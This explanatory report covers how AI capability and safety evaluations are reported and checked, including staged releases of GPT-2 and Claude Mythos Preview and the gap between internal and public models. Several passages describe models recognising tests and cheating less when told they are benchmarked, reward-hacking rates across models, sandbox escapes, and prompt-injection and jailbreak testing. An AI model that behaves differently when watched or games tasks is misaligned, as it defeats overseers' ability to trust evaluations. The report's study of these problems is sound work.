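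Epoch offered several possible explanations. OpenAI might have used better tools around the model or let it compute for longer. The two tests also used different sets of problems. OpenAI's had 180, while Epoch's had 290 from a later edition.

If the later edition kept all the old problems, the 110 it added could explain at most about 10 of the 15 missing points, however hard they were. A score of 25% on the original 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. A model that still solved those 45 but failed every new problem would have scored 15.5% on the later edition's 290 problems, not 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the margin of error on Epoch's figure is only about 3.5 points either way.

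The remaining difference probably came from the model and its computing time. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% required "aggressive" computing settings, and its chart also showed a lower figure close to Epoch's. In April, an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model that used less computing power.

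OpenAI's number was accurate for a configuration of o3 that customers could not buy. It was a fair lower bound on what the model could do with strong elicitation, but it overstated what the product could do. In a safety test, weak elicitation causes the opposite and more dangerous error, a low score that a determined attacker could easily exceed.

### Chosen benchmarks and perfect scores

Developers also choose which scores to put on a model's launch page. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, and more than doubles its pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Some of the other results come from tests that OpenAI devised. Yet thezvi notes that Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, put the two models about level. All of these results can be correct. A customer who buys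 the model for legal work may care most about the legal test, but the launch page is a poor basis for judging which model is more capable overall.

Other tests have become too easy to be informative, a problem called saturation. FrontierMath has since gained a harder fourth tier, and in 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on it. The same page reports 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos 5.2 also scores close to 100% on that test. Once two models score near 100%, a test can't show which is better, or how much more dangerous the next one will be.

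Because questions from public tests may end up in the training data, OpenAI also built an internal hacking test from recently disclosed flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). During the test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is much stronger evidence of its ability than a perfect score. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, so they have to trust the developer's results. As public benchmarks saturate, more of the evidence in system cards will probably come from private tests.

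### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this is the hardest problem to fix. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when it tested GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

Anthropic measured how common the problem is in Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of its behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model privately treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points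 out that the card gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results, including the drop in sandbox escapes.

Two days after the launch, an outsider had already published a rough attempt to find out. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which the public version of the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

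This was a quick experiment on a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a plain warning. But if the result holds up, tests that the model recognises as tests will make it look more honest than it is. Anthropic could run the same comparison across its whole set of behaviour tests and publish both numbers.

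### What outsiders can add after launch

The experiment was possible because Fable 5.2 was on sale. Public access also lets one organisation run the same test on every developer's models, whereas developers' cards rarely compare failures in this way. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and the company publishes the underlying results.

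One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. peralice gives approximate results from a third benchmark, HoneyBench, which is unfinished.

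| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | HoneyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | about 30% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% | – |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% | – |

Opus 5.5 cheats in 4%, 11% or 30% of cases, depending on the test. The rate on any single test is therefore almost useless for predicting what a customer will see. The ranking of models is more reliable, at least when the differences are large, since both Gray Swan and CheatBench put Anthropic's models far ahead of Grok and Gemini.

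One kind of safety also doesn't guarantee another. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per question would miss.

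Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is not a disinterested party, though it pays for the public tests itself and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, which makes its own models, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model on the prompt injection test, at 94.3%. The tracker's tests also share a more serious limitation with the developers' own. If Fable 5.2 can detect that Anthropic is testing it, it may well be able to detect that Gray Swan is.

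### A standard for reporting tests

Better reporting would remove some of these difficulties. In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It sets out what a developer should publish about a test of dangerous abilities, starting with benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and includes a three-page template.

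Under STREAM, a developer first explains which threat the test relates to and how it wrote and graded the questions. It then describes the elicitation, including which version of the model it tested and what tools the model had. It reports the model's results with their uncertainty and a human baseline, so readers can tell whether a score of 60%, for example, is worse than a student's or better than a specialist's. Finally, it explains how the results led to its conclusion and which results would have led to a different one.

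Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to state which version of o3 it had tested and how much computing time it had used, and the 15-point gap would have surprised fewer people. The rules would also address thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold. STREAM would help less with test awareness, since a developer can document a test perfectly even if the model recognized that it was being tested. STREAM is also voluntary, and it covers how developers report a test, not whether they run the right one.

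## What did the public learn when GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview were released in stages?

When a developer releases a model in stages, most people cannot test it at first and must rely on what the developer and its chosen testers publish. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In both cases, outsiders eventually confirmed much of what the company had said about the model's abilities, but they learned far less about how much harm a full release would have done.

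### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a piece of text, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights, and at first released only the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

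| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First edition of OpenAI's report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and code for a detector |

Larger versions generally wrote more reliable text, so OpenAI planned to study each size before releasing the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences, and the public time to become more wary of what it read.

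In February, outsiders could test only a model with one-twelfth as many parameters as the one OpenAI was worried about. The sample texts published in May were more helpful than a description would have been, because researchers could use them to train programs to recognise the largest version's writing six months before they could run that version. But until then they could not give it their own prompts or see what it would write after further training on propaganda.

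### What OpenAI's partners and imitators found

OpenAI gave four research groups more access, either by sharing the larger versions of GPT-2 under a non-commercial agreement or by providing a secure connection through which they could generate text. Two of the groups had results by the time OpenAI published its final report, while those at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin were still working on bias and detection.

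Kreps and McCain of Cornell University gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, picked the most readable continuations and asked people to rate them. People found the 355-million-parameter version's texts credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two largest versions, which was roughly the same as for real articles. Because hand-picking makes a model look better, the researchers then ran a second study with an automated process. It found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, and the largest version's advantage lay mostly in its best texts. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away. This gave OpenAI useful evidence that the last stage of the release would add less risk than the one before.

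The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text that mostly matched each ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, detected only a small share of this text, but it rarely flagged human writing as machine-written, so a platform could still become suspicious of an account that posted many such texts.

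OpenAI's tests supported its concern about size. A simple detector identified the smallest version's writing 88% of the time and the largest version's 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more sophisticated detector reached about 95% on the largest version.

Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released its largest version. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. The Brown group released a similar model for download in August, partly to show that replication was possible. OpenAI had by then withheld its largest version for only about six months. When it announced GPT-2, the company did not know how quickly others would catch up, and Solaiman and colleagues report that it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

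OpenAI also watched for misuse on public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. After the news coverage in February, some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It cited this result, the partner studies and the many harmless uses people had found when it released the full model in November. It acknowledged that its monitoring would probably miss misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals.

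OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could write convincing fake news, but the harm it feared did not visibly follow. Perhaps the model was never very dangerous, or perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare. The closest thing to a test is the Brown model, which was public for about three months before OpenAI released its own largest version. OpenAI's monitoring still found no significant move towards misuse, which favours the first explanation, at least for the unskilled users OpenAI could observe.

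Four years after GPT-2's staged release, Solaiman noted that it had caused debate, while others still recommended the approach. Serious research on a model's social effects can take weeks to years, so the nine months for GPT-2 was not excessive. A stage also lasts only as long as the developer can keep the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

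### Anthropic announces a model the public can't use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using for six weeks, and published a 244-page system card and a programme for giving defenders access to the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

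The main claim was that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, almost all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

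The system card covered much more than hacking. According to claudefa.st's summary, it reported that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, and 100% on a set of 35 hacking exercises. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions was very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also judged that the model was not dramatically speeding up AI research, but said it was less confident of this than for any previous model.

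On the first day, any competent programmer could read the old code and confirm the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later show it had the details in April. But confirming that a flaw is real doesn't show how much effort or human help went into finding it. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who raised this problem and complained that people couldn't evaluate the model for themselves.

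Some outsiders tried to estimate Mythos Preview's ability from published scores. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) compared earlier models' general test scores with their time horizons in METR's tests, measured in hours of human work. The pattern suggested a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* instead converted the apparent speed-up in Anthropic's progress into doublings of the time horizon, starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated 87 hours. The estimates differed by a factor of more than five, and neither forecaster could run the model to check which was closer.

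### Testers with access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed outside test. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested whether it could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

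The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the equipment, so the result reveals little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

The simulations were also easier than many real targets. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against good defences. With wider access, more companies could have tried the model on copies of their own networks, with their security teams watching. Project Glasswing's partners could do this, but they did not have to publish their results.

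Organisations outside the programme had to make decisions with this evidence. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, German banks consulted authorities and security experts about the risks. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could test the model on its own systems.

METR added an estimate on 8 May. It times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those (METR, 2026).

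Donahue's forecast matches METR's minimum, but it may still have been far too low. METR's upper bound for Opus 4.6 had been 60 hours, so the plausible ranges for the two models overlap heavily, and the test is a poor guide to how much better Mythos Preview was. Public access would have let other people try the model on their own long projects, though it would not have given METR more long tasks. Evidence from those projects would have been weaker than a controlled test but better than none.

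### Two versions under one name

Both AISI and METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Alexander Barry, who co-wrote a later review by Epoch AI, pointed out that this version was notably weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. METR labelled its result "early", but AISI's first post simply called the model Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the company-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the early version. It also finished the industrial simulation, which the early version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company-network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos Preview.

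Sceptics had good reason to say that Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5, whose launch had not led to a catastrophe. They were comparing GPT-5.5 with a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one the partners were using. Users found a mismatch between versions of OpenAI's o3 within days because they could test the one on sale, but the public had to wait for AISI to get the newer version of Mythos Preview.

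### Could cheaper models do the same?

The strongest challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a startup with a commercial interest in the matter because it runs its own AI system for finding software flaws. AISLE couldn't test Mythos Preview but could test whether the showcased results required such a model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE isolated the code containing two of the flaws and gave it to eight small, cheap models that anyone could use.

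All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

Outsiders quickly checked AISLE's work. By 9 April Chase Brower, an X user, had given one of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one reliably recognised that the repaired code was safe, and four were wrong about it in most runs. Fort accepted that such a tool would overwhelm programmers with false alarms, and argued that a well-designed system around the model has to filter them out.

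The first results spread more widely than this correction. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small models could reproduce most of the showcased analysis, and several well-known security experts and commentators cited the study. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models had been told which code to examine and given hints about what to look for. Finding the relevant code is much of the work in a large program. Fort had stated that the experiments did not test a search from start to finish, and he conceded that Mythos stood out in building working attacks.

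AISLE answered part of the objection with a second study, *System Over Model*, in which a simple program using small models scanned whole codebases without being told where to look and found the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. AISLE knew about that flaw when it designed the program, so the new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed are better evidence. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that finding flaws required a model like Mythos Preview. They can't show how much better Mythos Preview would have done, because AISLE could not run it on the same code and count its false alarms.

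Even people who had publicised the announcement became less certain. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to complaints that one of the organisation's videos had been too alarmist. He was "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated.

### Epoch AI weighs the public evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, is the most thorough outside review. It separates finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that Anthropic had announced together.

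For the second skill, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Epoch considers this clear evidence of a large jump, but the exact size is less certain, partly because Epoch had to rely on scores others had published. It read some off AISI's charts and took others from Anthropic and from XBOW, a security company with access. It could not examine XBOW's test in detail. It also had to leave out the newer version's success in the industrial simulation because AISI had not published an average score.

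The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 2 June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding roughly 150 organisations.

But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. To tell how much was due to the model and how much to the spending, a tester would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and the same budget. Any well-funded research group could have done this if Mythos Preview had been public, but only Anthropic and the organisations it had admitted could use the model. Epoch concluded that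 the model's advantage on a fixed budget was still unclear.

Partners' own reports were mostly favourable. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that result covered several advanced models, including some from OpenAI.

The least flattering result came from curl, heavily checked software that transfers data over the internet, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Curl's maintainers still said it raised few false alarms, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, agreed. Four wrong reports out of five is a poor rate, but five reports take little time to check. The overall false-alarm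 rate, which the Schneier on Security essay had asked for in April, would have been far more useful than either impression.

The evidence on whether Mythos Preview was overhyped is therefore mixed. Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance in building attacks held up. The model was also very good at finding flaws, but earlier models may have been nearly as good, and readers could not tell from Anthropic's announcement.

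### Fable 5 opens part of the model to the public

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how quickly Anthropic had moved from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so the change was less abrupt than it looked. Outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards had been inadequate in April, or how much they had improved by June.

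The public could now test many of Anthropic's claims about general ability. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new model ranked first on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and led tests of coding and office work. These results were only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, which was a different model.

The public still could not test the hacking claims. Fable 5's filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those included nearly all the sessions in which someone might have tested the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with the filters on, so users could learn nothing about the underlying model from a failed attempt.

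The launch did let the public test the filters. Outsiders whom Anthropic had paid to attack them before launch spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters on almost any request. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. The public could also see how often the filters blocked harmless work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected the filters to block less harmless work over time. A US government order in June interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic later restored it.

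### What open access added

GPT-2's staged release ended with the largest version public, so anyone can download it and repeat the Cornell experiment or try a better one. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available and began replacing it after two months. Most people will therefore probably never be able to check the claims Anthropic made about it in April 2026.

OpenAI also gave outsiders better material to study during the delay by releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 and samples of the largest version's writing. Anthropic could not safely do the same, because the equivalent samples would have been working attacks on software that people still use. But it could have published Mythos Preview's results, including false alarms, on a large set of flaws that programmers had already fixed. The November card for Mythos 5.2 partly does this by reporting a test on published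 flaws.

The public also learned from models that others built. Students replicated GPT-2, which showed that its abilities did not depend on anything only OpenAI knew. GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulation, which showed that Anthropic was not the only company able to build a model that performed that well on it. Neither result could show whether the developer's forecast of harm was right. When a company withholds a model and no disaster follows, the warning may have been mistaken or the precaution may have worked.

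Mythos Preview's system card described in great detail what Anthropic believed about the model. The limited release let a few organisations test parts of that account, and everyone else had to rely on them. Anthropic chose these organisations, and some had reasons to avoid criticising the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, were launch partners and also offered the model to other participants through their cloud services. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, anticipated this problem after GPT-2, warning that outside auditors might appear to risk losing early access if they published unflattering results. The verdict from curl shows that some criticism of Mythos Preview became public, but nobody outside the programme can know what other participants did not publish.

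The Stanford report recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access. In 2019, after lengthy negotiations with each partner, OpenAI had made the more modest proposal of vetting organisations once and then letting them use several models on the same terms. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in October 2026, when it moved Project Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access that also covers future models. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work, but Anthropic still runs the programme.

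## How far ahead of public knowledge are the models companies keep to themselves?

Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. For most of that time, outsiders could neither test the model nor read about it, and they learned of it before the announcement only because Anthropic misconfigured its website software. Developers regularly have models that only their staff can use. Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the gap between these models and public knowledge, but a simple calculation and a few disclosures from 2026 give a rough idea of its size.

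### Why staff get the best model first

A developer needs time to test a new model for dangerous abilities, repair faults and build safeguards before selling it. Letting staff use the model is part of the testing, because people doing real work run into problems that a fixed set of test questions misses. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described problems in its safety processes that it found only after it began using the model.

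Developers also want to use a new model in their own work before releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for writing code, generating training data and other tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, all of which can help build the next model. A company that didn't use its best model until launch day would lose weeks of that help while its competitors kept using theirs.

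A model can bring risks as well as benefits before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could sabotage research inside the company. Tests shortly before launch do little to prevent these harms if staff have already been using the model for weeks, so METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

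Mythos Preview was the first model whose behaviour Anthropic reviewed for 24 hours before opening an early version to staff. The review was meant to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic already suspected that the model was unusually capable, and a day is not long to examine such a model.

### Fifteen weeks from staff to public

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since staff began using the model |
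|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to staff | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its card | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, a public model of similar ability | 105 |

The public waited six weeks for a proper account of Claude Mythos and fifteen weeks for a comparable model it could use. A leak revealed the model's existence twelve days before that account. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post in which Anthropic called Claude Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned that it was far ahead of other models at hacking. Anthropic blamed human error, closed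 the store to the public and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

Once Anthropic had confirmed the leak, it was strong evidence that the model existed, but it showed little about what the model could do, because the passages Nolan quoted were launch copy with many superlatives and no scores. Leaks of this kind are also more likely to reveal models that a company plans to sell. The draft already had headings and a publication date, and a company has no reason to write launch copy for a model it intends to keep to itself.

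### How much ability does a delay hide?

A delay in months can be converted into a difference in ability if we know how fast models are improving. METR estimated in November 2026 that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that length doubles every D months and the public gets each model L months after the staff do, the best internal model is always L/D doublings ahead. It can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

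2^(L/D)

The table gives this factor for three delays, at METR's doubling time and at one twice as long.

| Delay before release (L) | D = 3.6 months | D = 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fifteen weeks | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Four months | 2.2 | 1.5 |

For example, if the best public model can manage a 10-hour task, a six-week delay suggests that the best internal model can manage one of about 13 hours, and a four-month delay suggests about 22 hours. Companies' delays matter more than they used to because progress is faster, as the right-hand column shows. When progress is twice as fast, a four-month delay suggests that the best internal model can manage tasks 2.2 times as long as the best public model can, rather than 1.5 times.

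The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, which it doesn't always do. According to Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, so the gap in that skill was probably far larger than 1.3 before the model was announced. The formula also assumes that the company releases the same model its staff first used. Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partners received a stronger one in April, so counting from the first day of internal use overstates the lead a little.

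Another assumption is that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't, because a test needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, D is longer for everyday work and the gap is smaller.

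The calculation also assumes that the company and its customers run their models in the same way. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power on their models than members of the public do. That figure is offhand, but with more computing power a company can get more out of the same model than its customers do.

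METR's test, as it stood in the spring, was too imprecise to confirm a factor of 1.3 or 2.2, because the top of its range for Mythos Preview was more than six times the bottom. The formula can still help judge whether a delay is likely to hide a modest improvement or an enormous one. For delays of a few months it suggests a modest one, so claims of a much larger gap need evidence of an unusual jump or a longer delay.

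### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering two models it had never announced, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, the last day the report covers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

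Anthropic staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many of its internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions it trains but never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

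The size of Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. At METR's doubling time, a month is only a 1.2-fold gain. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suspects the index understates Model 2's ability, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool the full range of general skills.

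That is plausible, but the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the research test, higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5 at least comparable overall. Some of Model 2's lead may therefore reflect a weak result for Mythos 5.

The gap in overall capability between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one seems to have been fairly small in July, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. For ordinary users, the gap was much wider in hacking and biology because of Fable 5's filters.

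The risk report is the best evidence any company has offered about a model of this kind. It includes a date, figures and some unflattering findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also became less confident in its judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models, which made it hard for Anthropic itself to tell how much better Model 2 was.

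No outsider checked the report, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an external review but had not done so. Anthropic also left hacking out of the report's core threats, although hacking was the main reason it had withheld Mythos Preview four months earlier. thezvi could only guess why the company was keeping Model 2 to itself. The model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to help competitors catch up. The comment to Axios about exploratory versions fits the first explanation best but doesn't rule out the others.

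### Proofs from models nobody else can run

Companies also reveal hidden models by publishing what the models have achieved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (Eisenstadt and Metz) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check on his own computer and had seen successful checks by at least three other mathematicians.

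A proof has a great advantage over a benchmark score as evidence about a model that outsiders can't use, because they can check the proof without the model. Its validity also doesn't depend on how the model was prompted or how much computing time it used. From a successful proof, we know that a version of Claude can contribute to mathematics at least at this level when it works with an expert.

Claude's share of the work is harder to determine. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not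 yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, and Alpöge knew which approach to try, guidance that most customers could not supply.

The evidence that a hidden model was involved is also weaker than the proof itself. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. The claim that it was an unreleased research version comes from an Axios report four days later. Even if that is correct, the proof doesn't show how far the public models lag behind. Measuring that would have required giving Fable 5.2 the same problem, guidance and amount of computing power. That experiment is now hard to run fairly, because new models may find the published proof online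 or have been trained on it.

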